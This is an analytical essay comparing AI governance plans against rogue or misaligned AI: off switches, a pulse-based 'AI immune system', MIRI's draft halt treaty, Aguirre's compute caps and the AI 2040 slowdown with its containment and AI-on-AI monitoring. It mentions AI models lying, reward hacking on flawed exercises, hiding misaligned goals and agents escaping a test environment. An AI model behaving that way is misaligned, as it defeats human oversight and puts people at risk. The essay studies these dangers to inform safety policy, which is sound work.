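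A shared process would have to settle how to carry out a decision as well as who makes it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine the case where cutting the power would be most useful, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power quickly within the law. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the government would have to go through the courts. Officials also might not find the machines, and in two recent incidents, on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues fault current proposals for concentrating on who should give the order instead of how anyone would carry it out.

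A more drastic version of Idea A also has problems. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the strength of the pulse tenfold, and covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AIs to hunt the rogue one, and found neither likely to be reliable.

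Vermeer concludes that countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because sudden action by one of them would be risky and probably insufficient. This is close to Critch's view. But Vermeer also weakens Critch's case by showing how much work it would take, even after people agree that humanity should have an off switch, to build one that would stop an AI that has already spread.

### The AI immune system

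Critch still wants humanity to change course substantially. He calls the result a pivotal outcome, whether it comes from one institution's pivotal act or from a pivotal process shared among several states and companies.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and gains a network of non-nuclear pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. One company could design the emitters, another could build them, and various governments could install them in their own territories. Critch asks readers to assume that this would be enough to make humanity safe, because he is interested in how it comes about.

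He argues that the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece instead of all at once. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains, and the participants won't keep alarming everyone else by appearing to plan a drastic change on their own. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no harmless AI could do the job, but takes it as a reason not to concentrate so much power in one place.

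Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded gentle only because Critch had described it vaguely. He asked what "way more secure" meant, how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence a country would face if it refused. He suggested that whoever ran the emitters would be a global dictatorship, and asked whether it was sure to stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had at least been frank in proposing "burn all GPUs", and he recommended George Orwell's essay on political language.

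Most of this objection is sound. A process that has to cover every computer must eventually coerce some people. Spreading the work among many institutions does not remove that coercion, but it does change who exercises it. If most of the world's governments enforced a treaty against a few that refused, the coercion would be like that of ordinary law, with some means of complaint and revision that a company's secret attack lacks. But we cannot tell whether Critch's process would be more like the treaty until he describes the institutions.

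Readers then argued about whether the immune system could detect a rogue AI. A pseudonymous engineer sketched a hardened design in which many machines would inspect internet traffic and send alerts to an isolated supervisor, using separate hardware that could transmit only one fixed kind of message. Each machine would also regularly signal that it was still working, and a person would review every alert before anything happened. An attacker who broke into one machine could then do little more than raise a false alarm or suppress a true one.

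The engineer thought hacking was the smaller problem. Even without being attacked, such a system could fail to recognise a rogue AI. He was not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour. He also believed that non-nuclear pulse devices still needed a chemical explosive. If so, triggering one would resemble firing a missile, which could be a problem if the suspected computer was in China or Russia.

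Another reader laid out the choice facing anyone who builds the detector:

| How the detector works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Imprecise and quick to act | It shuts down nearly every computer |
| Imprecise and slow to act | A rogue AI can go unnoticed |
| Precise and never updated | The designers must get a very hard problem right once, without using newer methods |
| Precise and regularly updated | A rogue AI can attack the updates or the people who write them |

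The option in the last row looks the least bad, and companies run most security software this way today. The immune system would then need permanent upkeep by people whom everyone trusts.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that this general approach would be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that well-behaved AGIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust their AI defenders, and the defenders would lack resources. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to fix this. The measures he considers sufficient are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or a massive defence system. Critch's emitters would arguably be part of such a system. If so, Critch and Byrnes disagree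 more about whether many cooperating institutions could build it than about what the world needs.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to shun pivotal acts. Suppose, he wrote, that there is a 10 per cent chance humanity will need a pivotal act. If researchers treat the subject as villainous, nobody will have prepared for that case. He would prefer decades of open discussion to a group rushing into a half-considered plan at the last minute.

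Critch could answer that talking itself causes harm, since rivals become afraid when they hear that someone is considering an attack. Bensinger's argument leaves out this harm. But the objection applies mainly to companies that intend to act, and outsiders can study an option without adopting it. Bensinger's own example was milder than burning chips. In it, a group could use AI to run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers, who would watch AI projects around the world and intervene narrowly before any of them became dangerous.

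He also thought that Critch's word "safer" covered both actions that are less likely to cause a disaster and actions that are less likely to be followed by one. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but many more people came to harm because there were too few tests. Similarly, a careful AI project that refuses to act alone may cause less harm itself and still leave everyone to die when a careless project finishes.

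Bensinger expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones already. Each extra institution in a process adds delay and another point where the plan can fail, and a delayed project may finish too late or skip safety work to catch up. He favours slowing the whole field, but not slowing the most careful group while it is aligning its AGI. The distinction between the two meanings is useful, and Critch's case for the process relies on the first. But the second also includes the harm a group does by frightening its rivals, so it does not automatically favour the act.

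### Small changes and partial agreements

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that talk of pivotal acts makes people overlook gradual change. As he understood the definition, it ruled out even considering a programme with an 80 per cent chance of getting another 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously, or asking which small shifts would together change the whole field. Arbital's exclusion of the 51% card is an example. Bensinger answered that he was happy to discuss processes, and that complexity was simply a drawback to weigh.

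Kulveit estimated about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that the solution would be something planned as a pivotal act. Bensinger estimated about the same chance that, if humanity is saved, it will be through a pivotal process. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while stating these low odds.

A comment on Critch's first post suggests a way to combine the two, based on a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with an aligned computer the size of Jupiter would not need anyone's permission, and a ruler of the world would not need a powerful AI. Neither is realistic, so a plan needs some of both abilities, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Like MIRI, the commenter thought that the AI should be as weak as the job allows.

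Critch liked this, and said the discussion had been presenting an either-or choice. He had considered writing about the best available compromises between doing the most good alone and preserving other people's boundaries and consent. He thought technical ability contributes more to the first and political ability more to the second.

The trade-off makes partial success on either side more valuable. If most governments already monitored their large data centres, a limited AI might only have to help find the hidden ones, which is a smaller and perhaps safer task than disabling every chip on Earth. The writer also noted that a shock can change politicians' priorities, though it does not make them wiser. A group that has already met the regulators and prepared its plans can then move much faster, just as a vaccine maker with factories and trial designs ready before Covid-19 would have got approval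 more easily.

### What the disagreement depends on

Kulveit traced much of the dispute to whether people expect progress to be smooth or abrupt. If AI improves gradually, outsiders get many warnings and small corrections can add up, but there may be no time for a process with many participants if a system goes quickly from harmless to lethal. He suspected that people on MIRI's side began with an intuition that intelligence comes in jumps and then found arguments to fit. They tended to expect gains in ability, failures of alignment and rescues all to be sudden.

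Bensinger denied that he believes in jumps in general. He argued that AGI is an invention, which doesn't work until one day it does, and that general reasoning carries over from one field to another. Humans did not evolve separate brain machinery for physics and chemistry, so an AI that becomes excellent at one should be close to competent at the other. On this view, the rescue must be quick because the danger arrives quickly. This is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but the case for a pivotal act still depends on abrupt progress. So far, the field-by-field progress that Amodei describes fits Kulveit's picture better, although gradual progress could still end in a jump.

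The likelihood of disaster by default matters at least as much. To use invented figures, suppose a group attempting a pivotal act has a 10 per cent chance of saving everyone, but makes disaster more likely if it fails. If disaster was already 95 per cent likely, the group should try, because the chance of survival would rise from 5 to 10 per cent even if the group's hostility eliminated every other chance of survival. If disaster was only 20 per cent likely, the attempt would increase the overall risk if failing raised the chance of disaster by more than about 2.2 percentage points. Critch could therefore be entirely right about fear and racing and still not persuade someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

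Critch's process also requires some AI to be impressive enough to alarm government officials while it is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the officials must then act before a stronger one appears. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process came first. Wentworth later wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his comparison with gain-of-function research, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities over the previous year. He added that there was still no ban and that one did not seem likely.

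## The case for halting the development of superintelligence

Some people propose a ban as the whole plan, with governments stopping anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. This would not require using a limited AI to rescue the world, or aligning any AI before the halt began. In Carlsmith's terms, the world would avoid the alignment problem and go without the main benefits of superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

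In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, wrote the prohibition out as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

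Their argument rests on less pessimistic assumptions than the argument for a pivotal act. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and they consider even that unacceptable. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A 10 per cent risk is a good reason to make large sacrifices, but it doesn't show that a halt is necessary, because a measure that sacrificed less would be better if it removed most of the risk. So the argument also needs the claim that nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, which would mean that no regulator or joint international project could make building one safe. As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that companies have not solved. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden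 material, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

### Four scenarios

Six months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had reached the same conclusion by comparing four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rated each response on the risk of loss of control, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in" of a bad order such as a stable global dictatorship.

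| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** the US government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on much as they do now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
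| **Threat of Sabotage:** states keep progress slow by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project resembles a pivotal act by a state. To succeed, the government would have to keep its lead, prevent theft and sabotage, survive an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI), and turn its technology into stable power over every rival. The resulting superintelligence would also have to be aligned, which Barnett and Scher think is extremely unlikely.

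"AI Governance to Avoid Extinction" argues that Light-Touch probably wouldn't last. Foreign governments would steal the companies' models, and some developers would release dangerous ones to the public. Better defensive technology might help, but biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Governments would also step in once companies' systems could affect national security. Threat of Sabotage works only while states can see each other's projects and stop them before a rival gains a decisive advantage. This might require so much mutual monitoring that the states would almost have built an off switch.

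Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and keep it stopped for decades. They mainly ask countries to build this infrastructure now, so that a halt is possible if leaders later want one. Someone who doubts that AI will turn against humanity could still support this as a protection against terrorism.

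The ratings are the paper's own judgments, and they make the halt look better than it should. The paper lists "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks, but this difficulty doesn't seem to affect the halt's low risk scores. The table therefore compares a halt that succeeds with rival plans that may fail. The paper also calls the halt "not a complete strategy" because it leaves open how development would safely resume.

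### What MIRI's draft would require

The draft treaty, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. Its authors offer the numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The United States and China would lead the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would form an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus and might later admit other powers. A technical body would run the halt from day to day, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would generally refuse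 to sell AI chips to outsiders.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and measures groups of chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
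| Training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Only with approved methods and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Developers had already exceeded these limits by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The proposal would limit models' capabilities instead if anyone could reliably predict them before training.

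The rule on clusters is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small hidden cluster wouldn't help a cheat much. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in under three hours. Countries would have 120 days to declare all their large clusters and move them into monitored facilities, though the owners could keep the chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Tracking looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them.

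### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on hardware would gradually stop working if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a little over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

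The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but members could not fund, teach or publish the rest, or let anyone in their territory do it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

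Inspectors could check chips more easily than ideas. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure a data centre's power use and rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables could prevent training. Intelligence agencies can probably find hidden data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but finding one with fewer than 100 would be very hard.

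To monitor research, officials would interview scientists, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and only a few hundred people may be essential to frontier development. The proposal acknowledges that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

### Violations, exceptions and the end of the halt

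A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could order up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. It could also impose closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect cheating by the other.

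As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a project in any country, even one that had not joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence core to the treaty. Allowing such attacks is hard to reconcile with the "low" risk of war in the earlier ratings, because the two countries most able to break the treaty both have nuclear weapons.

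Existing chatbots could stay in service under the treaty, and work on self-driving cars and medical technology could continue. The technical body could approve training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for uses it judged safe. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it then worked towards superintelligence.

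The treaty has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include years of proven success in alignment research, expert agreement that its methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The treaty's proponents think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They would also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment and to prevent a few people from gaining too much power.

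They list several drawbacks of such a treaty. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet.

The draft may also be going out of date. According to the draft, controlling training would be enough because the AIs of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. Once AIs can do most AI research, governments would also have to monitor what people do with existing models, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. Lifland and colleagues think AI able to replace a company's research staff will probably arrive during 2027.

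### A narrower ban

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much narrower ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. An "oracle" that answers expert questions in any field but takes no action is general and intelligent but passive. He calls systems like these "Tool AI" and wants people to keep building them.

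His objection to superintelligence applies even if alignment succeeds. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand what the company was doing, let alone direct it.

To prevent superintelligence, he proposes an international cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on the total computation behind any AI's output, and another of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second on its speed. Security features in the chips would help enforce both. If a system stayed under the caps but combined the three properties, its developer would be liable for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulators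 would later require licences as well.

MIRI's treaty would restrict AI much more than Aguirre's proposal. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft, and no existing model had reached it when he proposed it. MIRI's treaty would stop almost all further progress in general-purpose AI, including the development of a passive oracle, which Aguirre would allow under licence. Both would allow narrow scientific tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so it would need no approval under MIRI's draft.

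Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" under his plan, because millions of human experts could use the tools that remain. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

The extra benefits come with extra risk. Aguirre concedes that a cap on computation probably won't prevent dangerous AI unless the cap is quite low, and that pushing one of the three properties very far tends to increase the others. For example, someone might easily turn a brilliant oracle into an agent. He also acknowledges that better methods would weaken his caps over time, since he doesn't propose to restrict research in general. His plan suits someone who trusts regulators to recognise a dangerous system before anyone builds it, but MIRI doesn't think anybody can do that yet.

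### A halt or a slowdown

The main alternative to a halt among people with similar fears is a verified slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a proposal it calls Plan A. It calls a halt "Plan S", short for "Shut It All Down".

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. In a response reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Plan A relies on people and AIs doing alignment research together, and he expects them to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen to it.

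Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a similar doubt. Early AIs may be too weak to solve the problem, and making them stronger increases the danger. People would also need AIs that were already aligned or safe to use despite being misaligned, and would find it hard to know whether they had them. If *AGI Ruin* is right that nobody would survive a fatal mistake, researchers could also test a solution only on weaker systems, so a wrong one might look right until it was used on a system powerful enough to be fatal.

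This is a strong argument against trusting a solution just because researchers and their AIs agree on it, but a weaker one against using AI in the research at all. Carlsmith expects AIs well short of superintelligence to be a great help, and people working without them can also be wrong. Soares doesn't think attempting Plan A would necessarily be fatal, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

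The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a halt but does not recommend one. According to Mowshowitz, its members think an agreement to halt would be unstable and hard to win support for, so they believe development has to continue and people have to see some of the gains. If the agreement collapsed, the result could be quite bad, because a country that had kept its chips through a long halt could resume training on a huge scale almost at once.

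MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this problem. The council could limit chip production to prevent stockpiling, and the treaty would also restrict research on better chips. Members could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. These measures would make a sudden collapse of the treaty less dangerous, but they would also make it harder to get countries to sign.

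Critics also argue that each country would do best by cheating while the others stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) counters that a halt can be in a country's own interest if the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is greater than the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe the danger is that large. A slowdown would face some of the same difficulty, because it also needs an agreement between the United States and China and checks on chips.

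### What people would lose by waiting

Aguirre argues that waiting would do little harm compared with rushing. If superintelligence arrives later and safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, while a rushed one could kill everybody. But people who die during the halt will miss those rewards, and roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and a halt would remove a 10 per cent risk of it killing 8 billion people, the halt would save 800 million lives in expectation. After about 13 years, as many people would have died during the halt.

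Few people expect superintelligence to end death overnight, and narrower tools would save some lives during the halt. Counting future generations would also justify a much longer wait. But for someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects a great deal from superintelligence, a 10 per cent risk is not enough to justify a halt of several decades. The usual reply is that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks first, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. This is right about extinction, but it leaves open how long people should wait to reduce the risk a little further.

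A halt could also leave people exposed to other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as pandemics. Suppose, with invented figures, that these dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. A thirty-year halt would then add about 3 percentage points of risk, which would be worth accepting to remove a 10 per cent risk from AI but not a 2 per cent risk. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also reduce several other dangers, including AI-designed weapons and conflict between states. AI tools that remained legal could help with some of the remaining dangers.

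The objection that enforcement would be intrusive is harder to answer. Under the proposed treaty, governments would track scientists and supervise computing. The proposal says that penalties for forbidden research may need to be severe, and even suggests that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. It argues that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. It also notes that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret.

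The comparison with those ten people is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but a lighter set of rules might avoid both dangers. The nuclear precedent is also legally unsettled. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. Aguirre's plan is less intrusive, since a handful of chip companies could do most of the enforcement without seeing anyone's data. But if training methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather restrict research on training methods.

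## The case for a verified slowdown

Supporters of a verified slowdown think AI systems will have to do most of the research that makes superintelligence safe, so they want to build systems good enough to do that research and then pause development for as long as the research takes. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as the least bad plan it knows of.

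In Carlsmith's terms, the world would avoid the alignment problem during the 2030s and solve it around 2040. Until then, AIs about as good as the best human experts would provide many of the benefits people want from superintelligence.

### What the extra time is for

Daniel Kokotajlo argues for delay in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A company in a close race might then have only a few months to work on safety before superintelligence, which he thinks is far too short.

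One reason for a slowdown is that a capable AI that ends up with the wrong goals may realise this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on tests to reveal the problem. Another is that several new kinds of AI may appear on the way to superintelligence, and developers may need to stop and retrain each of them more than once, so the delays add up.

Kokotajlo also gives examples of safety measures that companies in a race neglect. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A model that passed its internal states directly from one step to the next, a design called "neuralese", might be five times as efficient but much harder to monitor. A company with time to spare could refuse to use it. Companies also train models on programming exercises, some of which can't be solved as intended, so the model can earn a reward only by cheating. With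 more time, developers could find and remove more of these flawed exercises.

These examples support a delay of a year or two more clearly than a delay of ten. The argument for a decade depends on who does the research. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few. Together they would do 100 billion years of thinking every year. Some experiments would still take time no matter how many researchers there were, and the calculation does not apply if the researchers are not honest.

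Delay would also help with problems other than alignment. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says he wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". A company with a six-month lead could end up with vastly better AI than its rivals during an intelligence explosion, but at an ordinary pace the same lead would not let anyone take over the world.

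### From a register of chips to a shared ceiling

In the story, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election. The following year, the new president offers China a deal. Both countries stop developing AI for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the two governments begin with the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to the factories.

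Next they register the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave only a small share for secret AI development.

The registered chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country can audit what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

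MIRI's draft treaty would use similar inspections to keep training runs small. Under Plan A, training resumes, but companies publish their methods, designs and the activity logs of their training data centres. The data centres that serve customers stay private. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the list of ingredients on food. Outsiders could see which values a company had trained into its AI, and safety researchers everywhere could learn from the results.

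Publication would also make cheating harder. If auditors came once a month, a company could break the rules between visits, or pass off dangerous training as harmless alignment research. Rival companies would be more likely to notice if they could read the logs as they appeared. Kokotajlo's co-authors were less sure that the public needed to see everything, and some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo thinks full transparency is perhaps the part of the plan least likely to happen, and he would be very happy with independent auditors who could check the underlying records directly.

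In the story, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train stronger models from the early 2030s, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Each government regulates its own companies. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip industry join a group called the Consortium.

The authors want most of the improvement in AI to come from additional computing power, and much less from new methods. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and safety techniques that worked on the old kind of AI may not work on a new kind. Plentiful chips would also make it easier to use a safe design even if it were inefficient.

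### A long stop at human level

In the mid-2030s, both countries stop raising the ceiling. By then, AIs match the best human experts in nearly every profession. The plan stops there because such AIs would be useful enough to transform the economy and speed up alignment research, but a human expert could still judge any particular piece of their work.

The number of AIs continues to grow after their abilities stop improving. In the story, the world economy is already growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and governments eventually limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots. They sell the rights to both and pay the proceeds to citizens. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower. The payments do give voters a reason to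 support the deal, though.

Safety in these years depends mainly on containment, because nobody yet knows whether the AIs are trustworthy. Alexander describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and report anything suspicious to humans. Other teams, including AIs trained to misbehave, try to break through these defences so engineers can strengthen them. If an AI escapes anyway, the authorities are prepared to bargain with it.

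Containment has already failed for agents well short of the level at which Plan A would stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A defender of the plan could reasonably answer that a company in a race had built that environment, and that the plan would put far more money and effort into containment. But this means that the plan relies on containment that does not exist yet.

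A sceptic commenting on Mowshowitz's post doubts that containment could work, arguing that people would lose control of a million AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, whatever the rules were, and that superintelligence would follow within a few years. Someone replying on the authors' behalf asks who would build it, since the authorities would be watching all AI research on legal chips and an illegal project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

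The reply deals with the risk that someone trains a superintelligence, but it deals less well with the risk that existing AIs gradually gain power through their ordinary work. By the late 2030s they would be doing most of the world's jobs. Human experts could check any one of their decisions but only a tiny fraction of the total, so most of the monitoring would have to be done by other AIs, which might share the same faults.

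Alignment research would begin with people using the contained AIs for whatever honest work they could get from them, and studying how changes in training affected the AIs' behaviour. Kokotajlo thinks a few years of this could produce AIs that really are honest and cooperative, though nobody could guarantee they would stay that way in every situation. These AIs would then look for a more robust solution, perhaps a new design whose good behaviour they could prove mathematically.

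The difficult step is recognising when the AIs have become honest. Researchers at MIRI expect the plan to fail there. Similarly, Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years of the deal, when they have the least experience. The plan allows the stop to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but this helps only if people know it is still unsolved.

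If all goes well, governments hand some of their power to AIs around 2040. Alexander distinguishes a "policy layer", which humans continue to run, from a "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. A president would still make everyday decisions, but if he ordered a missile launch for no reason, an aligned AI would refuse. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the narrative. He says that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

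### Mutually assured compute destruction

Suppose that a deal to slow down began in 2029, when the leading companies were a year away from superintelligence. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the remaining work might take only a month, because there would be many more chips in the world. One proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. If both did so, they would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

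Kokotajlo suggested two methods to 80,000 Hours, and would use both. In the first, American chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Either country could shut down the other's new data centres without using force, by withholding the codes. But officials might not trust this method, because an engineer might find a way to forge the codes.

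The second method is cruder but harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, each country could seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. This would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips before the enemy could take them. If Canadians or Mongolians objected, he thinks other countries would accept the data centres in return for money, influence or part ownership.

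A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, along with a growing part of its economy. Kokotajlo considers this an advantage, because no government would use the threat to win a tariff dispute. For the same reason, MACD would not settle most disagreements. He imagines a Chinese company working on AI that learns continuously from experience, which might become much more capable and also defeat existing safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator approved the work and the American government objected, the Americans could publicise the danger, impose tariffs or threaten other penalties. They would destroy the chips only if they feared the project more than the economic damage.

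*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries would need a way to settle disagreements before they reached that point, and asks whether the plan is to have regular Cuban Missile Crises. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. He also argued that transparency and MACD would be a significant improvement even if countries had to improvise the rest. They would probably be a significant improvement over an unrestrained race. But governments would constantly have to decide whether new training methods were safe, so the lack of a procedure for this is a serious gap.

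### Why not go slower?

Some supporters of a verified slowdown think a race would leave too little time to solve alignment, but they also see dangers in waiting. One is that an agreement to slow down may not last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but have now expired, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

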